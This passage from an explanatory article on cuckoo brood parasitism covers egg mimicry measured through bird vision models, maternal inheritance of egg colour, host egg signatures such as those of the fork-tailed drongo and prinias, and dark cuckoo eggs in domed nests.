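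### Measuring a match as a bird sees it

Humans have three types of cone, the cells in the retina that respond to colour, whereas songbirds have four, including one that responds to ultraviolet or violet light. Researchers therefore measure the light an eggshell reflects with an instrument and calculate how a bird's eye would respond to it.

A spectrophotometer lights a small patch of shell and records how much light it reflects at each wavelength. Drobniak and colleagues took 12 readings from each egg, each covering about 3 mm². If $R(\lambda)$ is the share of light that the shell reflects at wavelength $\lambda$, $I(\lambda)$ is the light falling on it, and $S_i(\lambda)$ is the sensitivity of cone type $i$, then the amount of light that the cone captures is

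$$Q_i = \int R(\lambda)\,I(\lambda)\,S_i(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

Dividing each of the four values of $Q$ by their total gives the egg a position inside a tetrahedron with one corner for each type of cone. A white or grey egg is at the centre. The direction from the centre gives the hue, and the distance gives the strength of the colour. The eggs of two species form two clouds of points, and the overlap between the clouds is one measure of how closely the eggs match.

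Two eggs can differ slightly in this space without a bird noticing, because cones are noisy. The receptor-noise model of Vorobyev and Osorio takes this into account. For an animal with only two types of cone, the difference between eggs A and B is

$$\Delta S = \frac{|\Delta f_1-\Delta f_2|}{\sqrt{e_1^2+e_2^2}}, \qquad \Delta f_i = \ln\frac{Q_i^A}{Q_i^B}$$

where $e_i$ is the noise in cone type $i$. The formula for four cones is longer but follows the same principle. One unit is a just-noticeable difference, roughly the smallest that the animal could detect in good conditions. If egg A is brighter than egg B but has the same hue, the two $\Delta f$ terms are equal and $\Delta S$ is zero, so researchers calculate differences in brightness separately.

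An average over the whole shell also doesn't capture spots. To compare patterns, researchers photograph the eggs and use software to measure the size of the markings, how much of the shell they cover and how strongly they contrast with the background. Mary Caswell Stoddard and Martin Stevens used models of bird vision to compare the colour and pattern of several host races' eggs with those of their hosts. They found that cuckoo eggs match most closely where hosts reject foreign eggs most often, so the trend Brooke and Davies reported does not depend on human eyesight.

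### One type of egg for two hosts

The trend does not hold everywhere. At the Polish fishponds, cuckoos lay in the nests of both reed warblers and great reed warblers. Great reed warbler eggs are clearly larger, brighter and bluer, but Drobniak and colleagues found no difference in size, shape, colour or shell strength between 47 cuckoo eggs from reed warbler nests and 15 from great reed warbler nests. The table gives their average differences between eggs in just-noticeable units, calculated using the cone proportions of a blue tit.

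| Eggs compared | Difference in colour | Difference in brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Two reed warbler eggs | 0.90 | 4.95 |
| Cuckoo egg and reed warbler egg | 0.97 | 6.32 |
| Two great reed warbler eggs | 0.58 | 3.43 |
| Cuckoo egg and great reed warbler egg | 1.28 | 6.26 |

Cuckoo eggs differ in colour from reed warbler eggs hardly more than reed warbler eggs differ from each other, although they stand out more in brightness. Cuckoo eggs match great reed warbler eggs less well. These comparisons used host eggs from different nests, and the eggs of a single female probably vary less, so a cuckoo egg may look odder to a warbler than it does in these comparisons.

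Surprisingly, the cuckoos match the less strict host better, possibly because they laid more eggs in its nests. At the Polish rejection rates, matching reed warblers perfectly would save about 27 of the 47 eggs, while matching great reed warblers perfectly would save about 12 of the 15. A cuckoo population with one type of egg would therefore gain more by copying the reed warbler. But great reed warblers may have thrown out some cuckoo eggs before anyone found them, in which case these counts understate their importance as hosts.

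Drobniak and colleagues suggest that the cuckoos may be at an early stage of adapting to both hosts with an intermediate egg. In mathematical models, a range of intermediate eggs can exist at the start of an arms race but eventually separates into distinct types. The study had only 15 eggs from great reed warbler nests, so it could have missed a small difference that already exists.

### Could other animals produce the match?

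Other cuckoos, as well as hosts, might remove a cuckoo's egg. Two cuckoos sometimes lay in the same nest, where only one of their chicks can survive. A cuckoo removes an egg before laying, so the second cuckoo would do best to take the first one's egg. If she does, a cuckoo egg that blends in with the host's would be safer, even in the nest of a host that never rejects eggs.

Davies pooled cases in which a cuckoo visited a nest that already held a real or artificial cuckoo egg. The visiting cuckoos showed no significant tendency to remove the real eggs. They removed matching artificial eggs more often than expected by chance, but not mismatched ones. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, though Davies thought the sample was too small to settle the question.

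Second cuckoos also visit too few nests to be the main cause of the match in reed warblers. They visited 14% of the parasitised nests at Davies's study site, so even if they had always removed the first cuckoo's egg, the losses would have been far below the 69% of mismatched eggs that hosts rejected. The gap would be smaller where cuckoos are more common. If cuckoos chose nests at random, a parasitism rate of 22% would lead to second visits at about 12% of parasitised nests, close to the 14% Davies found. A rate of 66%, the highest at one of the Chinese sites, would lead to second visits at about 44%.

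Great spotted cuckoos in Europe and Jacobin cuckoos in India provide further evidence against the theory, because both lay eggs that match their hosts' very well but neither removes an egg from the nest.

The theory is more plausible in Australia. Michael and Lesley Brooker found no evidence that hosts there reject mismatched eggs, yet Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo lays eggs that closely match its hosts'. They think cuckoos removing each other's eggs may be the only selection pressure on egg appearance in such cases. Davies replied that this explanation still needed evidence that Australian cuckoos choose which egg to remove.

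Predation might also produce the match, because an odd egg could make a clutch easier to spot, and a predator that eats the clutch eats the cuckoo's egg too. But dunnocks also lose eggs to predators, and the cuckoo eggs in their nests are a very poor match. Predation also doesn't explain why cuckoo eggs match better where hosts are stricter about rejecting odd eggs. This argument is indirect, and a better test would be to compare how often predators rob nests with matching and mismatched artificial eggs.

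### How does a daughter lay the right egg?

Selection by hosts can maintain a match only if daughters inherit their mother's type of egg. In other birds, genes for egg colour come from both parents. If cuckoos were the same, a female whose mother laid blue eggs and whose father came from a race with speckled eggs might lay an intermediate egg that neither host would accept. This would not be a problem if males mated only within their own race, but the races would then gradually become separate species. Davies cites observations by Hiroshi Nakamura in Japan that individual males in fact mate with females that specialise on different hosts.

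In the 1930s, biologists suggested that genes on the W sex chromosome might determine the colour of a cuckoo's eggs. Female birds have one Z and one W chromosome, while males have two Zs, so only daughters inherit the W, always from their mother. A daughter would therefore lay her mother's type of egg whoever her father was. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a small amount of DNA that also passes down the female line. Sceptics objected that the W is small and varies little, so it seemed unlikely to account for so many types of egg. In chickens, the gene for blue eggs is on an ordinary chromosome, which both sexes inherit from both parents.

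In *Ancient origin and maternal inheritance of blue cuckoo eggs*, Fossøy, Sorenson and colleagues (2016) tested the idea on blue eggs, the cuckoo's most distinctive type. They took DNA from chicks and unhatched eggs of seven host races in eight European countries and traced the samples to 104 mothers, counting each female only once. They compared the races using a measure of genetic difference that runs from 0, for populations that share the same variants in the same proportions, to 1, for populations that share none. The Finnish cuckoos that lay blue eggs in redstart nests scored between 0.90 and 0.995 against the other races for mitochondrial DNA, and their W chromosomes were also highly distinct. For two genes that fathers also pass on, the scores were only 0.01 to 0.22.

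Among museum eggs, too, every blue egg belonged to one maternal lineage and every egg of another colour to the other. This was true even in one population where both types occur together, from which Fossøy and colleagues sampled 24 blue eggs and 9 others. If fathers had any significant influence on egg colour, mating between races would quickly have broken this association.

The two lineages separated about 2.6 million years ago (give or take 0.8 million), before several recognised cuckoo species diverged from one another. Blue eggs probably evolved between then and about 670,000 years ago, when the blue-laying cuckoos of Europe and Asia last shared a common ancestor. Fossøy and colleagues think the eggs evolved in Asia and that blue-laying females later spread west and mated with local males. After enough generations, their descendants would differ from other local cuckoos only in the DNA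 that passes from mother to daughter.

### What the whole genome added

Fossøy and colleagues could not say whether egg colours other than blue are also inherited through the mother. They also assumed that the relevant genes were on the W chromosome, though a daughter inherits her mitochondria from her mother too. Merondun, Fossøy and colleagues addressed both points in *Genomic architecture of egg mimicry and its consequences for speciation in parasitic cuckoos* (2025), using the genomes of 298 common cuckoos and 50 Oriental cuckoos, a closely related species. The birds represented 15 egg types.

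In the common cuckoo, the background colour of eggs depends mainly on the maternal line, and this is not limited to blue eggs. All 116 single-letter DNA variants that Merondun and colleagues linked to blue eggs were on the W chromosome. But they also found that mutations had repeatedly arisen in mitochondrial DNA, and that a gene that helps assemble part of the mitochondria's machinery had long ago moved from an ordinary chromosome to the W. They suggest a tentative link between mitochondria and egg pigments through the chemical pathway that makes heme, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin. Mitochondria may therefore affect egg colour, which Fossøy and colleagues had considered unlikely.

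Spots and speckles depend more on genes from both parents, so a father from another race could still give his daughter the wrong speckles. Part of the original puzzle therefore remains unsolved, because hosts such as reed warblers notice markings as well as background colour. The researchers found no maternal inheritance of egg appearance in the Oriental cuckoo, but the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence's *Cuckoos* (2025) explains that all the Oriental cuckoo eggs in the study were whitish-green and differed only in their markings. Both species may therefore follow the same rule, with the mother determining the background and both parents influencing the markings. A commentary on the study, *How common cuckoos adapt to multiple hosts* (2025), calls the picture a "complex geographic mosaic" because the races also differ in where they live.

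The effects of host and geography are hard to separate in Korean cuckoos. According to *Ecological Context Constrains Host-Associated Genetic Structure in the Common Cuckoo*, mainland cuckoos lay blue eggs that match those of their main host, the vinous-throated parrotbill, while cuckoos on Jeju Island lay whitish eggs that match those of the meadow bunting. The two groups belong to different maternal lineages, which is consistent with egg color being inherited through the mother, but the lineages could also differ because one group lives on an island.

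*Evolution and genetic architecture of sex-limited polymorphism in cuckoos* avoids this problem for another female trait, plumage. Female common cuckoos are either grey or reddish-brown. The researchers sequenced 14 grey and 8 reddish-brown females from a single Hungarian locality where all cuckoos use the same host, and traced the difference to maternally inherited DNA. The maternal line can therefore carry lasting variation in plumage as well as egg colour.

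Egg mimicry inherited through the mother relies more on new mutations to adapt, because the W chromosome does not swap segments with a matching chromosome as ordinary chromosomes do, and so can't combine useful variants from different birds. In University of Cambridge's *Scientists crack egg forging evolutionary puzzle*, the biologist Claire Spottiswoode expects this to slow the African cuckoo finch, which also inherits its egg mimicry from its mother, in adapting to its hosts' new defences. Such a lineage may gain new variation when a gene moves from an ordinary chromosome to the W, as happened in the common cuckoo.

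A daughter's eggs will match only if she lays them in nests of the right host species. Biologists have long supposed that a young female learns to recognise the species that raised her and later seeks it out. Brooke and Davies tested captive cuckoos for this learning and did not find it, and in 1999 Davies knew of no field evidence that daughters use the same host as their mothers. The genetic results provide some indirect evidence that they do, because maternal lineages could not have kept to hosts with matching eggs for so long if daughters had chosen nests at random.

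### When does specialising create new species?

Since females can mate with males of any race without losing their egg colour, specialising on a host does not have to split the species. The Max Planck Institute reports that common cuckoos across Eurasia are almost identical in the DNA inherited from both parents. However, races may interbreed less in some places. Fossøy and colleagues cite an earlier study that found some preference for mating within the same race where three races breed in the same area.

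Bronze-cuckoos, a group of small cuckoos that includes several Australian species, have evolved chicks that resemble their hosts' chicks, because the hosts reject chicks that look wrong. Langmore and colleagues (2024), in *Coevolution with hosts underpins speciation in brood-parasitic cuckoos*, combined two decades of behavioural research with DNA from old specimens. They explain in *Cuckoo Chicks Are Sleeper Agents in Evolutionary Arms Race* (Scientific American) that they extracted DNA from museum eggshells because cuckoo chicks are hard to find in the wild. In northern Queensland, little bronze-cuckoos use two small songbirds, the large-billed gerygone and the fairy gerygone. The cuckoos that use each host have chicks that match that host's, and the two groups have diverged genetically into separate subspecies. Geographic separation can't explain the split, since both hosts live in the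 same area.

Langmore and colleagues also compared lineages across the whole cuckoo family. Lineages that harm their hosts most, for example by killing all the host's young, split into new species more often than lineages whose chicks grow up alongside the host's and lineages that raise their own young. They were also more likely to split without geographic separation. This supports the idea that more harmful parasitism speeds up the formation of species, because it puts hosts under stronger selection to detect the parasite. But the evidence is a correlation across lineages, which may differ in other ways, and the Queensland birds are still subspecies.

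Heavy losses to hosts also can't be enough by themselves to split a cuckoo into separate species, because common cuckoo chicks kill the whole brood too and the common cuckoo is still one species. The difference may be which trait has to match. Only females lay eggs and only females carry the W chromosome, so genes on the W can control egg colour without affecting sons. A bronze-cuckoo chick has to pass as the host's own whether it is male or female, so both sexes need the right genes on their other chromosomes. If parents from different races produce chicks that match neither host, hosts will reject more of them, which favours cuckoos that mate within their own race.

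## How can a host beat an almost perfect forgery?

A cuckoo's egg can match the average egg of its host species and still look wrong in most nests if each host female lays eggs with her own colour and pattern. Biologists call this individual look an egg signature, and it stays nearly constant for each female. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested this defence more than a century ago, after studying egg rejection in south-eastern Africa.

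Hosts that rely on signatures, the markings particular to one female's eggs, throw out eggs laid by other females of their own species. But Oriental reed warblers accept one another's eggs, so a cuckoo that matched the species' typical egg would probably fool them.

### What a signature needs

How well a signature works depends on how much one female's eggs vary and how much females differ from each other. Suppose eggs differ in a single trait, such as darkness, with standard deviation *s* among the eggs of one female and *S* among the averages of different females. Suppose also that the parasite copies the host population perfectly, so that its eggs have the same average and spread as the hosts' eggs.

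A host that remembers her own average and rejects any egg more than 2*s* away from it will lose about 5% of her own eggs. The gap between her average and a foreign egg has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2S^2+s^2}$, so the chance that she accepts the foreign egg is

$$P = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{2s}{\sqrt{2S^2+s^2}}\right)-1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. If females differ no more than the eggs within a clutch (*S* = *s*), she accepts 75% of foreign eggs. At *S* = 2*s* she accepts 50%, and at *S* = 5*s* only 22%. The forgery is perfect on average in every case, and she loses the same share of her own eggs in every case.

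Only the ratio of *S* to *s* matters here, so halving the variation within clutches helps a host population as much as doubling the variation between females. A second trait also helps if it varies independently of the first. If *S* = 5*s* for both traits, a host that checks both accepts about 5% of foreign eggs, though she now loses 9% of her own. If the traits always vary together, so that darker eggs always have bigger spots, checking the spots adds nothing and she still accepts 22% of foreign eggs.

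### The African cuckoo and the drongo

The African cuckoo (*Cuculus gularis*) is a good test of this defence because it mimics its host's eggs very accurately. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (*When perfection isn't enough*, 2023) studied it in southern Zambia, where it specialises on the fork-tailed drongo, a black songbird. They found cuckoo eggs or chicks in 17.3% of 196 drongo nests over four years. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish-brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched. Cuckoo eggs cover the same range, and the researchers sometimes overlooked one until it hatched.

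Measurements confirmed that the cuckoo eggs closely resemble drongo eggs. To a drongo's eye, the average egg of each species should differ by 0.12 just-noticeable units in colour and 0.56 in brightness, both too little to see. Of four measures of pattern, only the share of the shell covered by markings differed. It was higher on cuckoo eggs, probably because more of them were blotched.

Lund and colleagues then used a statistical classifier to sort the eggs by species from the colour and pattern measurements. It classified 65.0% of cuckoo eggs and 67.1% of drongo eggs correctly, modestly better than the 50% expected by chance (*P* = 0.007). A version that used summary variables did no better than chance. A similar analysis of the African cuckoo finch, whose mimicry is less exact, classified 87.2% of the parasite's eggs and 72.7% of the host's eggs correctly.

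The researchers replaced one egg with another drongo's egg at 114 nests and watched for four days to see how the drongos responded. They chose a similar-looking egg where they could, because they estimated that drongos would have kept only about 10 of 114 randomly chosen eggs, too few to show what makes an egg acceptable. Even with this matching, the drongos kept 38 eggs and rejected 76. They mistakenly removed one of their own eggs at six nests, along with the foreign egg at two and instead of it at four.

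The best predictor of these decisions was an overall distance that combined the differences in five measures of pattern. Adding colour did not improve the prediction. Using several traits makes sense for a host whose parasite matches the population's eggs so well. If cuckoo eggs had reliably larger spots, drongos could look out for large spots, but because they don't, a difference in any trait might give away a particular cuckoo egg in a particular nest.

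Lund and colleagues fitted a curve that gives the chance of rejection for any overall distance. They then paired real cuckoo eggs with real drongo eggs at random 1,000 times and used the curve to calculate a predicted rejection rate of 93.7%. To check that variety was responsible, they repeated the calculation as if every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg. The predicted rejection rate fell to 35.9%. Variety therefore cuts the predicted acceptance rate of cuckoo eggs about tenfold, from 64.1% to 6.3%.

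An estimated 10 in 114 randomly chosen drongo eggs, or about 9%, would be accepted in another drongo's nest, hardly more than for cuckoo eggs. The cuckoo could therefore gain very little by mimicking drongo eggs in general more closely.

### Can a cuckoo live on these odds?

If an African cuckoo lays 20 eggs a year, drongos should accept 1.26 of them. Only 20.2% of drongo nests at the site survive to fledging, so the cuckoo would have about 0.25 fledglings a year. In the common cuckoo, 27% of eggs produce a fledgling, so a female that lays 20 eggs should have 5.4 fledglings.

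Lund and colleagues suppose that an African cuckoo lives for eight or nine years, which would give a female about two fledglings in her lifetime. They suggest that the species may have evolved a slow way of life that tolerates such losses. But to keep numbers steady, each female must leave on average one daughter that breeds. If she raises only one daughter and one son, every fledgling would have to survive to adulthood, which hardly ever happens in wild birds. A long life doesn't solve this problem, because the estimate of two fledglings already assumes one. They also suggest that drongos at this site may be unusually well defended and that cuckoos may keep arriving from places where hosts are easier to fool, which fits better.

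The simulation may also overstate rejection. It used only 28 independent cuckoo eggs, and the fitted curve explained only about 30% of the variation in drongos' responses. The 17.3% parasitism rate is hard to reconcile with it, too. If drongos had already accepted every cuckoo egg the researchers found, cuckoos would have to lay an average of 2.7 eggs per drongo nest (0.173/0.063). Either the researchers found many of these nests before the drongos had responded, or drongos reject fewer cuckoo eggs than predicted.

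Pairing eggs and nests at random could also make the simulation underestimate cuckoos' success, because real cuckoos may choose nests with matching eggs. But the simulation leaves out clues such as the sight of a cuckoo at the nest, which probably make drongos more likely to reject eggs.

The contrast between 93.7% and 35.9% is more reliable than either figure alone, since both come from the same eggs and the same curve. But the curve describes drongos that evolved with varied eggs, and drongos whose eggs all looked alike might have evolved a different standard.

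### How many kinds of egg is that?

The drongos' success at rejecting parasite eggs is equivalent to about four bits of information. Suppose hosts lay *n* equally common types of egg, and each female accepts only eggs of her own type. A randomly laid parasite egg then has a 1/*n* chance of acceptance. The drongos' acceptance rate of 6.3% is almost exactly 1/16, so they do as well as a population with 16 equally common types. That corresponds to $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, as much information as four independent yes-or-no features would provide, such as blue or white and speckled or blotched.

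Copying the whole range of types does not help the parasite. If hosts lay type *i* with frequency $p_i$ and parasites lay it with frequency $q_i$, the chance of a match is

$$P(\text{match}) = \sum_i p_i\,q_i$$

When all *n* host types are equally common, every $p_i$ is 1/*n* and the sum is 1/*n* whatever the parasites lay. So a parasite population that lays every type does no better than one that lays a single type.

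Parasites can match more often if some egg types are more common than others. Suppose half of the hosts lay type A, a quarter lay B and a quarter lay C. Parasites that copy these proportions match 37.5% of the time, while parasites that all lay A match 50% of the time. Selection therefore favours parasites that lay the most common type. Hosts with rarer types then raise more young, and those types spread. This frequency-dependent selection tends to keep the types about equally common, which is when parasites match least often.

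Drongo eggs grade into one another, so the sixteen types are an equivalent, not a count. Some of the four bits also come from the drongos' strictness, since they would reject about a third of cuckoo eggs even if all eggs were alike. Variety itself reduces the share of cuckoo eggs accepted tenfold, which is equivalent to ten types, or 3.3 bits.

One African warbler, the zitting cisticola, does lay distinct types of egg, so it allows a direct test of the 1/*n* rule. Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, describe its eggs as blue or white, with markings that are small speckles or large blotches and either pale or dark. No eggs have dark blotches, so there are six types. The researchers placed another female's egg in each of 90 nests. The birds rejected 51 of 52 eggs of a different type and kept 35 of 38 eggs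 of their own type. If the types were equally common, the birds should accept one cuckoo finch egg in six (16.7%). A prediction based on real cuckoo finch eggs was 15.2%.

The cuckoo finch also parasitises the tawny-flanked prinia, a small warbler whose eggs vary continuously. The same method gives a much higher acceptance rate for this host. The table converts the three rates.

| Host | Parasite eggs accepted (predicted) | Equally common types that would give this rate | Bits |
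|---|---|---|---|
| Fork-tailed drongo | 6.3% | 16 | 4.0 |
| Zitting cisticola | 15.2% | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 34.7% | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The bits in the table measure the information that hosts act on, and eggs may hold more. To a human, prinia eggs look at least as varied as zitting cisticola eggs, but prinias tolerate larger differences. The drongo figure comes from a separate study with its own measurements, so small differences between rows mean little.

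Distinct egg types also ease the trade-off between the two kinds of recognition error. Zitting cisticolas made few errors of either kind and removed one of their own eggs at only one of the 90 nests. Few eggs fall between the types, so a host can set her threshold in the gap, where it spares her own eggs and excludes the other types.

It is odd, then, that other hosts do not lay distinct types. Dixit and colleagues point out that distinct types benefit the whole population, whereas selection acts on individual females. A female that lays an intermediate egg may do well because no parasite copies it, and as her descendants multiply, they fill the gap between types. If so, the zitting cisticola's distinct types may be temporary. Four host species are also too few to show that distinct types cause the low error rates, because the species may differ in other ways.

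### Unpredictable combinations

Four yes-or-no features give 16 egg types only if they occur in every combination. If blue eggs always have speckles and white eggs always have blotches, colour and marking together count as one feature. The number of types drops to eight, and the parasite's chance of a match doubles.

Some egg traits are probably linked unless selection separates them. Bigger spots cover more of the shell, and one reddish-brown pigment colours both background and markings, so a bird that makes more of it may change both at once. Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, investigated whether parasitism weakens such links. They measured nine traits of colour, brightness and pattern in museum eggs collected in southern Zambia from 11 warbler species and 11 weaver species. The cuckoo finch parasitises five of the warblers,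 and the diederik cuckoo parasitises seven of the weavers.

They compared the species by entropy, a measure of unpredictability from information theory. For *k* traits that follow bell curves, it is

$$H = \frac{k}{2}\log_2(2\pi e) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log_2\sigma_i + \frac{1}{2}\log_2\det R$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of trait *i* and *R* is the table of correlations between the traits. The middle term grows as each trait varies more. The last term is zero when the traits are independent and falls as they become correlated. For two traits with correlation *r* it equals $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1-r^2)$, so a correlation of 0.87 loses one bit.

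Parasitised species had higher entropy (*P* = 0.003), mainly because their traits were less correlated. That result held (*P* < 0.01) however Caves and colleagues classified species with an uncertain history of parasitism. Hosts also tended to vary more in each trait, but this was significant only under the main classification (*P* = 0.034).

A host population can therefore make its eggs harder to copy by recombining existing colours and markings, without laying more extreme eggs. That may be easier than widening the range of each trait, since eggs must also stay camouflaged and protect the embryo from the sun. The entropy scores can rank species but can't be converted into counts like the 16 types above, because entropy for continuous traits depends on the units of measurement. The scores also include differences that a host may not notice.

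### Do hosts improve both parts of the signature?

Biologists long expected parasitised species to lay eggs that are both more alike within a clutch and more different between females, but tests gave mixed results. Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, proposed that a host needs only one of the two. If eggs differ so much between females that parasites rarely match hers, a host gains little from making her own eggs more uniform, and if her eggs are so uniform that she can spot even a close match, she gains little from laying unusual ones. Biologists call this strategy-blocking, because one effective defence removes the selection for another. The idea fits the calculation at the start of this section, where only the ratio of the two kinds of variation mattered.

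A later analysis covered 806 clutches from 25 warbler and weaver species, including most of those in the earlier study. Parasitised species did not have more uniform clutches than unparasitised ones (*P* = 0.91). Among parasitised species, those with less predictable combinations of traits had less uniform clutches (*P* = 0.03), but unparasitised species showed no such relationship (*P* = 0.84). So hosts appear to specialise in either uniform clutches or unpredictable combinations of traits.

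Two hosts, the tawny-flanked prinia and the red-faced cisticola, reject parasitic eggs about equally well, although their own eggs look quite different to humans. The prinias lay eggs of many colours, while the cisticolas lay only turquoise eggs with blotches or fine dots. Both species combine their egg traits unpredictably and have rather variable clutches.

The evidence for strategy-blocking is still fairly weak. The difference in slope between parasitised and unparasitised species was only just significant (*P* = 0.05), and was no longer significant when the researchers corrected for the species' shared ancestry (*P* = 0.07), left out two unusual species or reclassified species that have parasites elsewhere in Africa. These checks included few species, so they are not strong evidence against the idea either.

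A different relationship was that species whose individual traits varied most between females had the least uniform clutches. This held in all species, parasitised or not, so parasites can't be the whole explanation. Caves and colleagues suggest that the gland that colours the shell may not be able to produce traits that are both repeatable within one female and random across females.

Introduced populations also fit the older expectation better. In two cited studies, hosts that had lived without parasites for 100 to 200 years had lost both uniformity within clutches and variety between females, which suggests that parasitism had been maintaining both. Perhaps a single species benefits from both, while comparisons between species mostly show which one each relies on more.

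### Which differences do prinias notice?

The prinia and the cuckoo finch show how far a host's eyesight limits its egg signature. In *Visual modeling shows that avian host parents use multiple visual cues* (2010), Spottiswoode and Stevens identified the cues that prinias use to reject eggs. According to Yan and colleagues' summary, four kinds of difference predicted rejection: colour, how the markings are spread over the shell, how large they are, and how much one size of marking dominates. Prinia and cuckoo finch eggs also differ most in these traits, so prinias rely on the most informative cues. Together, such cues explain about a third of the variation in rejection.

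Other hosts of the cuckoo finch use other cues. In *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, Spottiswoode and Stevens found that contrast between an egg's markings and its background predicted rejection in red-faced cisticolas but not in the other two species they tested. No trait seems to be the best cue in itself, because a trait's value depends on how well the local parasite has copied it.

Prinias nonetheless ignore what looks to humans like the clearest clue. All prinia eggs have thin scribbled lines, and cuckoo finch eggs have none. In *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry*, Dixit, Choi and colleagues (2023) included measures of line-like markings in a classifier, which correctly identified 86% of cuckoo finch eggs and 91% of prinia eggs. They also painted five scribbles on each of 17 cuckoo finch eggs and put them in prinia nests. If prinias used scribbles,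 they should have rejected these eggs less often than eggs without them. They rejected 65% of the scribbled eggs, compared with 57% of 14 eggs painted with blotches and 62% of 13 eggs brushed with water.

The groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but there is no sign of one. Prinias may be unable to see the scribbles, since birds are typically about ten times less sensitive to contrast than humans. If so, the cuckoo finch would gain nothing by copying them. This is also a reason for caution about classifiers, which can separate eggs by differences that the host never uses.

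### Is a more complicated pattern better?

A signature should also be hard to copy. According to Mary Caswell Stoddard and her colleagues, as cited in *Can explainable AI classify shrike (Laniidae) eggs by uncovering species-wide pigmentation patterns?*, a good signature is repeatable within a clutch, distinctive between clutches and complex. In 2014 Stoddard, Rebecca Kilner and Christopher Town published a pattern-recognition program, NaturePatternMatch, that measures these qualities. It finds local features in a photograph of an egg, roughly the individual markings, and records each one's position, size and direction. Among hosts of the common cuckoo, they found that signatures of intermediate complexity were easier to recognise than simpler or more complex ones.

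Dixit, Apostol and colleagues (2022), in *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law*, used the program to study how prinias perceive complexity. They replaced one egg in a prinia nest with another prinia's egg, chosen to match in colour and simple pattern so that only subtle differences remained. Prinias rejected 19 of the 119 eggs in the analysis. They scored each egg's complexity from six measures, including the number of features and how irregularly they were placed, and weighted the measures so that differences in the score best predicted rejection. Because the score was fitted to these data, they also tested it on separate experiments from 2007–2009, where it again predicted rejection (*P* = 0.024).

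Weber's law, a rule from the study of human perception, holds that people notice differences in proportion to the size of what they compare. It is easier to tell 5 spots from 6 than 50 spots from 51. To test whether prinias follow it, Dixit and colleagues compared versions of the expression

$$\frac{|a-b|}{b^{\,k}}$$

where *a* is the complexity of the foreign egg and *b* the average complexity of the host's own eggs. If *k* is 0, prinias respond to the absolute difference, and if it is 1, they respond to the proportional difference. The best fit was *k* = 1.13, with a plausible range from 0.40 to 1.88. The range excludes 0 but is wide, as one would expect from only 19 rejections. Proportional difference in complexity explained 14% of the variation in rejection.

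A more complex signature is therefore harder for a parasite to forge, but it also makes small faults in the forgery harder for the host to notice. If the parasite's patterns were as complex as the host's, hosts would do better with simpler eggs. At present, cuckoo finch eggs are less complex than prinia eggs (*P* < 0.001), so simpler prinia eggs would only be more like the parasite's. This difference gives prinias a small advantage, since at its typical size, complexity alone would lead them to reject only about 16% of eggs.

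### Why the cuckoo finch runs short of new patterns

Cuckoo finches could in principle gain by copying the prinias' newer or more complex patterns, but the way they inherit egg appearance probably hinders this. Spottiswoode, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host-parasite coevolutionary arms race*, showed that a cuckoo finch inherits her egg type from her mother alone, as is largely true of background colour in common cuckoo eggs. This applies both to the resemblance to a particular host species and to the variety within each host race, which roughly follows the range of signatures in that host. The match to the host therefore survives mating between races.

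Prinias inherit egg appearance from both parents, so they can produce new combinations of egg features. Suppose, as a simplification, that one prinia family carries genes for blue eggs with speckles and another for white eggs with blotches, and that separate genes control colour and markings. When the families interbreed, some descendants will lay blue eggs with blotches or white eggs with speckles, without any new mutation. If two founding families differed in four such features, their descendants could eventually lay all 16 combinations. Two cuckoo finch lineages that differed in the same four features would lay only their original two combinations until new mutations arose.

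Some prinias lay olive-green eggs, which cuckoo finches do not match. Spottiswoode and colleagues think this is probably because cuckoo finches cannot combine genes from different lineages, since selection should now favour any cuckoo finch that could lay such eggs. A host whose eggs no cuckoo finch matches has an advantage over her neighbours until some parasite lineage acquires her egg type, so that type should spread. Prinia eggs have in fact changed over recent decades.

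The genetic explanation is plausible, and Dixit and colleagues also offer it as a reason for the simpler patterns of cuckoo finch eggs. They add that the parasite may have had less time to evolve markings, and both explanations may be true. The cuckoo finch's closest relatives lay plain white eggs, whereas the prinia's closest relatives lay patterned ones, so the cuckoo finch probably began to evolve markings later than its host.

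Removing the genetic limit would not necessarily solve the parasite's problem. The African cuckoo already lays the full range of drongo egg types, yet drongos still seem to reject most of its eggs, because a female cuckoo that lays at random can't match her egg to the nest. She would do better if she could choose nests that suit her egg, but the two parasites in the Zambian egg collections, the cuckoo finch and the diederik cuckoo, apparently lay haphazardly among their hosts' nests.

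## Can a parasite win by giving its host nothing to recognise?

To go unnoticed, a parasite's egg has to resemble the inside of the nest, which may differ little from one host to the next. The African cuckoo's egg, by contrast, has to match a particular female's clutch.

### A dark egg in a dark nest

Several Australasian bronze-cuckoos lay plain olive-brown or olive-green eggs among their hosts' pale, speckled ones. The difference is obvious in daylight, but the hosts rarely remove the dark egg. Langmore, Stevens and colleagues, in *Are dark cuckoo eggs cryptic in host nests?* (2009), proposed that the hosts fail to notice it because their domed nests let in little light.

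Three pieces of evidence support the idea that some cuckoos evolved dark eggs because they are hard to see in dark nests. According to a family tree of the cuckoos, dark eggs evolved from a different ancestral type in a group that uses only hosts with dark nests. Two species that lay dark eggs use hosts with relatively dark nests, while a close relative whose hosts have brighter nests lays eggs that mimic the host's. A calculation based on bird vision also found that the dark eggs of Gould's bronze-cuckoo (often treated as a form of the little bronze-cuckoo) are hard to see inside host nests. The first two points involve few species, and the dark egg may have evolved only once, so the link with dark nests could be a coincidence.

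Other Australian hosts fit the pattern. *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* reports that hosts with domed nests rarely remove even plastic eggs that look nothing like their own, while the hosts of the pallid cuckoo and the Pacific koel that build open cup nests routinely remove them.

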